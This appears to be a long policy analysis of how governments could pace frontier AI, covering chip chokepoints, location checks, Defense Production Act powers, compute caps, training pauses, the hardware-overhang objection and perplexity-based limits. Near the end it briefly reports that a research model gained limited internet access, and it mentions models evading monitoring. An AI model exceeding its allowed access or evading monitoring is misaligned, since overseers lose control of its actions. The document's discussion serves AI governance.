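| Lithography machines | 1 (ASML) | Netherlands | 2–3 years |
| Leading-edge wafers | 1 (TSMC) | Mostly Taiwan | 6–12 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | South Korea, United States | 6–12 months, longer if buyers have stockpiles |
| Advanced packaging | 1 (TSMC) | Mostly Taiwan | 4–9 months |
| Chip sales | About 5 large designers | United States, China | 1–6 months |
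| Building permits | Many local and state governments | Wherever the site is | 1–4 years |
| Grid connection | Many utilities and grid operators | Wherever the site is | 2–4 years |
| Operating clusters | 5 leading labs and the cloud companies that supply them | Mostly United States | Days to weeks |

The delays for wafers, memory and packaging apply if a government stops factories that are already running. Blocking a new TSMC plant would take two years or more to have an effect, because the existing plants would keep producing chips. Restricting permits or grid connections also has an effect much sooner at a running site than at a planned one, as the lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines showed.

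The steps in chip production that the fewest companies carry out are mostly outside the United States. An American president can't order ASML or TSMC's Taiwanese plants to stop, and would need the Dutch or Taiwanese government to agree or give in to trade pressure. The leading labs' operating clusters, however, are mostly in the United States.

### What a halt in chip sales would do

If governments agreed to stop all sales of AI chips at the end of 2026, the world's stock a year later would be only 40% of what it would have been if it had kept growing 2.5 times a year. But it would still be as large as on the day sales stopped, about 50 million H100-equivalents. A training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest with a public estimate, needs about 160,000 H100-equivalents for three months, or 0.3% of that stock (calculations).

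The halt might not affect any training run for over a year, because a leading lab could train a model with about five times Grok 4's compute by reallocating chips it already has. The lab would run short of chips for experiments and for serving customers sooner, because these use most of its compute.

Intervening upstream therefore suits a government that knows years in advance that it will want slower growth. A government alarmed by a model in 2029 would get little help from a lithography ban imposed that year. Reversing the policy would also take time to have an effect, because labs would have to wait for factories, racks and buildings to catch up.

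### Acting on clusters that already run

A government can act on an operating cluster immediately. The crudest method is to turn off the power, which requires no knowledge of what the chips are doing but also cuts off everyone who uses the lab's products. To stop only a training run, the government has to know which chips are training and which are serving customers.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, argues that the US government could, with almost no preparation, make companies slow frontier development. One proposal would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and another 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes.

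Even a rule this strict would leave enough compute for a frontier run. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the remaining 5% would be 87,000. These could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months (calculation), more than most of the Claude models of 2026 took to train. Such a run would leave the lab no compute for unpublished experiments during those months, so the rule would mainly slow the search for better methods.

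Without inspection, companies could also easily evade the rule. A company could let an outside firm generate training data with its model, report the compute as serving customers, and buy the data back. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the compute reported as serving customers was used for that. There is some precedent for this, since METR has already had employee-level access to some of Anthropic's systems.

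Auditors could also measure chip use directly, for example with devices that tap the network between chips. A badly designed tap could expose users' conversations. The AI Futures Project considers auditors and penalties sufficient within one country but wants stronger hardware checks for an agreement between states. A state is better able than a company to tamper with equipment, and it could keep "dark compute," chips that the other side doesn't monitor.

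### How much of the stock a new safeguard would cover

Chips could do some of this monitoring themselves. A chip might report its location, which would help catch smugglers, or its use, which would help detect large training runs.

Suppose every chip sold after a certain date has such a safeguard, and old chips stay in use. If sales have been growing by a factor of g a year for a long time, the total stock grows by the same factor. The chips that existed t years ago then make up 1/gᵗ, or g^(−t), of today's stock. The chips sold since then make up the rest:

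coverage = 1 − g^(−t)

At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, coverage reaches 60% after one year (1 − 1/2.5) and 84% after two (1 − 1/2.5²). The table also shows coverage if growth slowed when the rule took effect (calculations).

| Sales after the rule takes effect | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5 times a year | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Grow 1.5 times a year | 53% | 74% | 84% |
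| Stay at the current level | 48% | 65% | 73% |

Coverage rises quickly in every case because current sales are so large compared with the existing stock. But the percentages overstate the gain in safety, because the share of old chips falls only as new ones are added, while the number of old chips hardly changes. If the rule took effect at the end of 2026, about 50 million H100-equivalents would have no safeguard, enough to train about 300 models of Grok 4's size at the same time. A group that controlled 1% of them could train three such models every three months (calculations).

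Labs use a chip design for frontier training for about four years and can still run experiments on it after that, so waiting for them to retire old chips won't solve the problem quickly.

If the rule took effect a year later, another 75 million H100-equivalents would lack the safeguard (calculation). Buyers might also stock up before the deadline, as Chinese firms did with HBM before the December 2024 controls.

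A safeguard that needs new circuits would take longest to introduce, because a company has to design it into a chip. If a decision in 2027 came too late for Nvidia's Feynman chips, planned for 2028, the safeguard might have to wait for the next architecture, around 2030. By then, at 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock of chips without the safeguard would be about 16 times as large as at the end of 2026 (calculation).

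Software could be much quicker. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points to working prototypes of software location checks on the H100. If companies could add the check to old chips with an update, coverage could be far higher than the formula gives. But owners would have to install the update, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

### How a location check works

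The leading proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Given the speed of light in fiber, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,000 kilometers away (calculation). A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another computer could answer in its place.

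*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares this method with the alternatives. According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), the comparison covered inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only signal timing and physical inspections met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did.

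The researchers were cautious overall about location checks. The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost that CSET calls "feasible but non-trivial." But the researchers also found significant shortcomings that they thought had received too little attention. They recommended letting companies try different methods before the government requires one, with a certified third party running the servers.

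The main shortcoming of location checks as a way to limit training is that they don't show how a chip is used. A chip in its registered building in Texas passes the check whether it's serving customers or training a model in violation of the rules. Regulators could distinguish the two only through usage reporting, which is further from becoming law.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the approval came a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

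Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Huizenga (2026), one of the sponsors, offered text in June that starts with an assessment of possible mechanisms. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defense bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other proposals to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. By October the full House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators were still discussing the Chip Security Act in November and expected to release a final text in December.

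The version approved in March has a narrow scope and a slow schedule. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a non-lawyer who read the text, quotes a deadline of up to a year after enactment. The Commerce Department could also accept "periodic" audits instead of electronic checks. Rehman points out that owners could move smuggled chips out of the building before an audit they knew was coming.

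The requirement applies only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would cover some old chips when their owners resell them abroad, but none that stay in American data centers, so the US government would learn nothing from it about training runs at home. About 28% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States. If that share holds for new chips, the rule would cover about 17% of the world's stock a year after taking effect and 24% after two years (calculation).

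The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't comment, and Foster has nothing in writing. Google's parent, Alphabet, uses a similar system to track its own TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* (2025).

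A more serious objection is that the checks could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit any built-in location system. A mechanism that could slow chips down or turn them off would be riskier, since an attacker who took it over could disable whole data centers. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier draft of the bill put off both usage reporting and remote slowing of chips until after a feasibility study.

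### How much warning a government would get

The time available to intervene depends on how a lab gets its extra compute. These estimates come from recent cases and construction times.

| Source of extra compute | First public sign | Warning before training could start |
|---|---|---|
| New gigawatt site | Land clearing | About 14 months to 4 years for the full gigawatt |
| New building at an existing site | Roof and cooling equipment | About 5 months after the roof is complete |
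| Renting a rival's cluster | An announcement, if there is one | Weeks |
| Reallocation within a lab's own sites | Possibly tighter usage limits | None |

Forecasts for new sites have been more accurate about size than about dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the site now has almost 1.5 million. Epoch AI's dates were mostly too early, so a government that planned around them would have acted early, which is safer than acting late.

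Watching only the largest site may not be enough. Epoch AI calculated from the trend at the time that the largest training run of late 2027 could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. No site is currently due to reach that size by then, so a run on that scale would have to be spread over several sites. Satellite images could show that all of them were operating, but not that they were training the same model.

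Warning is useful only if it gives a government enough time to act. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act for 19 months, longer than xAI needed to turn cleared land into a gigawatt site. Agencies can move faster under existing laws. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on data centers abroad took effect three days after it was announced. *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the rule limits remote access. The rule therefore also applies to chips that are already running, which older export rules mostly didn't cover.

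Warning of a reallocation can only come from inside the lab. If labs had to tell auditors before starting a run above a certain size, the government would have at least the length of the run to respond. Three months is enough to stop a run if the government already has the legal power to do so.

### Powers over chips in American law

US law gives the government more power to direct chips toward a national purpose than to keep a lab from using its own chips. The main example is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Under Title I, the president can require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, and can allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Agencies give an order a priority rating, and the supplier must fill it before unrated orders, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains.

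A rated order under Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) could give the government first claim on Nvidia's next chips or on a cloud company's existing ones. To use Title I, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). AI chips might well meet these conditions. AI Futures Project lists the DPA as a possible way to control the supply of compute, but the president's legal authority to use it to keep chips idle, instead of taking them for defense work, would be much less certain.

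The act doesn't allow the government to seize data centers. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Berg and Ho's national project, which would take over private companies' compute, would therefore have to rely on rated orders, the owners' consent or a new law.

The DPA can also expire at inconvenient times. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025, and they were due to end again on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft of a stopgap spending law (2026) included an extension. The law was signed in early September and funds the government until December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). If the DPA extension has the same end date, as other extensions in the draft do, the powers will lapse within days unless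 Congress renews them. A separate House bill would extend them to 2031, but the president could then use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency regulate certain international transactions. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this power doesn't include imposing tariffs. Paul, Weiss's *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the decision separates regulating imports from taxing them. A president therefore can't use IEEPA to put a tariff on imported chips, but the ruling leaves room for bans and licenses. IEEPA would be of little use against a purely domestic training run, because it covers international transactions.

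State and local governments control most permits, and their decisions can block a new building but not a training run in an existing one. Local governments also have no particular reason to coordinate with national AI policy.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes giving the federal government more power than current law allows to block or deter dangerous deployments. This power would apply to models that large companies train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. However, it would take effect after training ends, when the lab may already be using the model for its own research.

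Voluntary commitments can fill part of the gap. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, include the owners of all five of the best-supplied labs. The auditors could become a source of the inside knowledge a government needs to act on operating clusters. But the deadlines cover audits and internal controls, not limits on compute, and a company could withdraw when a race became close.

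### The same powers could speed up a race

The government has already used the DPA to try to increase energy supply. Title III of the act lets it make purchases and provide loans, guarantees and subsidies. President Trump invoked it in April 2026 to expand natural gas infrastructure. In October, the administration put DPA money into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Boudreau's *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (2026) reports that the Energy Department was also using the act to get more capacity from existing power lines. These projects are not only for AI, but electricity is one of the main things new data centers wait for.

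The act has also come up as a way to pressure a lab. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes the act's part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

In a race, priority for chips would probably be worth more to the government than money. The Defense Department requested $30.4 billion of DPA funding for 2027, much of it for chemicals, minerals and munitions. The whole request equals about 3% of the nearly $1 trillion that companies spend on AI infrastructure each year (calculation). A rated order could move a national project to the front of the queue for chips that other buyers reserved years ago. The world's supply wouldn't grow, but the project could get its chips months or years sooner.

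Inspections show a government where the chips are and what each cluster is doing. It can use that information to stop a dangerous training run, or to work out which clusters to combine for a larger one. AI Futures Project explicitly relies on the United States being able to speed up again if China were about to take the lead. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US stopped advancing.

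## Limits on training and the problem of accumulated hardware

A government that can find and stop large training runs still has to decide which ones to stop, and for how long. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. Many of them did not want a halt. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed the letter, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate."

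Several groups have since proposed specific limits. Under nearly all of them, chips would keep arriving while the limit was in force.

### What the proposals would limit

A compute threshold can trigger extra requirements or cap the size of a training run. Anthropic's June 2026 plan uses 10²⁵ FLOP as a trigger. *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) explains that a large company's model above that threshold would need outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The company could still train a model of any size.

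The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, restrict dangerous research, and move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a monitored site. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would take five years to reach that limit. But the world's 50 million H100-equivalents could do over 150,000 runs of that size at the same time, so inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip (calculations).

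The AI Futures Project describes four options for the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The second requires companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to published safety research. The third lets companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth caps the risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

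In a related plan, Larsen and Dean would let each company use at most 15% of its compute to improve capabilities.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Pacing the frontier would block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

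| Proposal | What it limits | What builds up meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large runs, unmonitored clusters and dangerous research | Chips, if production continues |
| AI Futures Project's pause | All training | Chips, and cheaper ways to serve models |
| AI Futures Project's 70% and 25% minimums | Compute for unpublished research | Chips in other uses |
| Larsen and Dean's 15% cap | Compute for improving capabilities | Chips in other uses |
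| AI Futures Project's nine-month lag | Use of new models in AI research | Better models |
| Amodei's 60–90 day wait | Use of new models in AI research | Better models, for a shorter time |

### Shares of compute and waiting periods

A limit on the share of compute cuts research at once, but research can then grow again with the stock of chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, a lab uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities. A 15% cap would reduce this by a factor of 4.4. If the lab's total compute grows 2.6 times a year, the capped share will equal the original amount after

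ln 4.4 ÷ ln 2.6 ≈ 1.55 years

or about 19 months (calculation). The AI Futures Project's minimums leave only 5% for unpublished research, and it assumes that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% would. Growth would cancel that larger cut after about two years (calculation).

Caps at these percentages therefore delay progress but don't permanently slow it. Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves AI) by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable policy.

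During a waiting period, a lab can keep using its chips to train models and to do research with its older ones. The wait matters more as models arrive faster, because it takes up a larger part of the time between them. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, found compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Setting politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

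The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days instead of 60 to 90. Amodei acknowledged the difference but argued that even 14 days prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve the next (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months (calculation). Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because research continues during each wait.

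Waiting periods also need auditors who can see how a company uses its chips. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could otherwise run its new model on chips it didn't report.

### The overhang objection

Critics of a pause argue that it would make the next jump larger because unused computing capacity would accumulate, a buildup known as a *hardware overhang*. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a ban on all AI progress that lasts five years and then ends completely. Hardware would keep improving during the ban, so labs could train far larger models as soon as it ended. If the number of H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold a year, labs would have about 120 times as many when the ban ended as when it began (calculation).

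In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon described a "computing overhang," in which cheap hardware accumulates while researchers look for the right software. Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that building advanced AI sooner would probably make its takeoff slower because there would be less spare compute. Reece reports that in November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless called for "evolving limits" on how far AI's intelligence exceeds people's.

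The objection is strongest against a ban on large runs alone, because most experiments could continue. Final runs use a minority of a lab's research compute. When the ban ended, labs would have more chips and better methods that they hadn't yet used at full scale. The table shows how much each would grow during a pause if chips increase by a factor of 2.6 a year and training efficiency improves by a factor of three or six a year (calculations).

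| Length of pause | Chips | Methods, at 3 times a year | Methods, at 6 times a year | Chips and faster methods together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 6 weeks | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.57 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 2.6 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 24 months | 6.8 | 9 | 36 | 240 |

After a year, the backlog of methods is larger than the backlog of chips at either rate. At sixfold improvement, methods account for 65% of the combined increase on a logarithmic scale. These columns assume that research doesn't slow down. It probably would somewhat, because researchers couldn't test which methods work in the largest runs and would have no new, stronger models to use in their work.

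A pause that spans a new chip generation further increases the possible jump in model size. Nesov estimates that replacing Blackwell racks with Rubin would let labs serve models three to four times as large. A pause from late 2026 to late 2027 would cover most of that replacement. Labs could then move from models built for Blackwell to models built for Rubin without releasing the sizes in between.

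But much of the hardware for a sudden jump already exists. Anthropic could have made a typical 2026 training run at least 18 times larger by using half of the chips it held at the end of 2025. A year of new chips would multiply that reserve by 2.6. So a pause would make a possible jump larger, but a jump would be possible even without one.

After a pause, the largest run in the jump would still need about three months, or longer if engineers first had to do smaller trial runs. A lab that catches up fully returns to the old trend but doesn't overtake it. It has the model it would have had without the pause, and it reaches every earlier level later than it otherwise would have.

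The main exception is a pause that changes what researchers work on. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* argued that labs short of compute would look harder for efficient methods. If some of those methods also worked at large scale, the labs could end up ahead of the old trend once compute became available.

### Which replies survive

A jump requires both a sudden end to the limit and the ability to catch up, according to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. Most replies to the objection are proposals for preventing one or the other.

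Governments could slow chip production along with training. If all sales of AI chips stopped three months into a twelve-month pause, the stock would grow to about 1.3 times its starting size instead of 2.6 times (calculation). This would prevent most of the hardware buildup, but not the improvement in training methods, which accounts for more of the jump after a pause. It would also require several governments to cooperate, and labs would then wait years for factories to catch up. Slowing chip production therefore makes sense only for a long pause that governments agree on in advance.

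They could also let labs use the accumulated capacity in steps. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* prefers caps that rise over time to an absolute pause, partly because nobody can predict when slowing down will help most. Suppose the chips available are B times what the cap allows, the cap rises by a factor of c a year, and the stock of chips grows by a factor of g. The cap catches up after

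ln B ÷ (ln c − ln g) years

After a twelve-month pause, B and g are both 2.6. If the cap then rises by a factor of 4.5 each year, the long-run growth rate of training compute, it will catch up in about 21 months (calculation). Raising the cap in steps is the best response when a limit ends in an orderly way, but it doesn't help if a company or country breaks the agreement, because nobody would then be enforcing the steps.

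Using the chips to serve customers makes a pause cheaper but barely reduces the overhang, because a lab can return them to training within days or weeks, although it would lose revenue and perhaps customers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger and calls idle or diverted compute "dry tinder." For an international agreement, it suggests modifying chips so that they can only run finished models, which would make them harder to return to training. It also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction," in which the threat of losing chips would discourage countries from breaking the agreement.

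A pause in training might lower demand for chips and reduce investment, so fewer chips would accumulate, but this objection is convincing only for pauses of several years. If investors wait for returns before paying for more, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues, they might invest less while labs can't train better models. But Nvidia places orders roughly two and a half years ahead, so a one-year pause would end before a fall in new orders had much effect on data centers. Labs that had to serve more customers might even earn more and keep buying chips.

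The objection has little historical support. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. In the comments on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, readers discussed a possible exception, the US Navy after the naval treaties between the world wars. Data on warship tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. This historical record is weak evidence about AI in either direction, because few technologies have depended on an input that grows by a factor of 2.6 each year.

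Whether an overhang makes a pause harmful depends on when extra time is most useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if faster progress later does more harm than the earlier delay does good. That could happen, because a pause that ended in a jump would shorten the late stage of an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project itself thinks time is most valuable then, when more capable models can help with safety research.

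Accumulated chips can also give a country a reason to pause. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. Epoch's figures for compute sold since 2022 imply a factor of about seven. Either way, the United States would keep most of that advantage if it stopped large training runs but kept buying chips. Those chips would make an American pause safer to try, but they would also make it more dangerous to end the pause in a hurry. Slowing chip production would reduce both effects, so a government worried about China has a reason to oppose it.

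### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the second pause and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

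These cases show that a leading lab can stop its most important training within days and restart it, without a government order. Many proposals assume that labs can do this.

One company's 11-day pause shows almost nothing about a year-long pause. In 11 days, the stock of chips grows by about 3%. Chip orders and data center construction don't change, and investors have no time to reconsider. Because only one company stopped, its rivals didn't have to trust one another. Nobody could detect the effect of such a small hardware overhang in later models, since ordinary differences between training runs are much larger.

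Anthropic's delay is longer, at least six weeks. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't satisfactory by then. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also moved technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, according to Parekh. Those transfers affect the backlog of methods, which would keep growing if the company only delayed training.

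In six weeks the stock of chips grows by 12%, and methods improve by 14% to 23% if research continues at full speed. Anthropic could therefore make up for much of a six-week delay by training a somewhat better model. A lab loses least from a voluntary delay when better chips are about to arrive, as Rubin racks were in late 2026. A short delay is therefore weak evidence that a lab would accept a long one.

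### Why fixed compute limits weaken

A fixed ceiling on training compute becomes less strict as methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a run at a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves after one year what would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ at the start. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to lower the ceiling to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. A three-month run takes about 32,000 H100s at the original ceiling and about 900 at the two-year ceiling (calculations). Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters while the number of chips kept growing.

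Some capable models already fall below the training compute thresholds in use. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking were each trained with less than half of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in EU law and Anthropic's plan, although Kimi K2 Thinking was only months behind the best American models.

Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it can improve a model greatly without another large pretraining run. A rule can count the compute it uses, but the same total FLOP then produces very different capabilities depending on how a lab divides it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Training limits also don't cover the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer.

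Developers can also get around a ceiling through *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller run then benefits from compute that another developer used. The AI Futures Project believes that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. If so, a ceiling on the largest American runs would also slow developers who copy them, even if their own runs were far below it.

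A fixed threshold also covers more developers every year. Epoch AI counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The forecast for 10²⁶ may be too high, because Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below that level. A threshold relative to the largest run so far would cover a steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year in the paper's median forecast. But a relative threshold rises whenever someone trains a larger model, so it can identify the leading developers but can't slow them down.

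### A limit based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting what pretraining achieves instead of how much compute it uses. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that labs compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gives each correct token a probability p, then

loss = average of −ln p

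perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers would agree on a perplexity limit and commit not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to pass a concrete milestone.

Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit automatically accounts for better methods. A lab that reaches the same loss with a sixth of the compute is just as close to the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

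OpenAI published results on this measure for 13 models, but it used a fixed set of text from its own codebase, so other labs can't run the same test to compare their models. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged: comparing labs, connecting perplexity to specific dangers, accounting for progress after pretraining, and not knowing how low perplexity can go. They think an outside organization could solve the comparison problem with a shared dataset.

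Recent progress also makes it hard to predict how soon a limit would take effect. According to Cotra and Denain, loss on OpenAI's dataset fell by 0.022 per year before February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterward. Labs would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss in about four months at the new rate, compared with over two years at the old one (calculation).

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Kaplan welcomed the data but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. First, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Second, a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3, whose loss is higher. Third, labs could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z zero probability and so never outputs it. Its perplexity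 is infinite, but it could still be very capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has found evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could also use the time to find better training methods.

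A loss limit therefore has its own overhang problem. A lab can use chips it no longer needs for pretraining for reinforcement learning or experiments, and any pretraining methods it discovers go unused until the limit changes. Larsen and colleagues warn that those methods could leak to other developers in the meantime. They still support the proposal as a first standard, but would prefer one that also restricted research into pretraining methods.

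Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would catch some of what loss misses, but labs can measure them only once a model exists. By then the lab has used the chips, and a limit based on these measures can only control what the lab does with the model.
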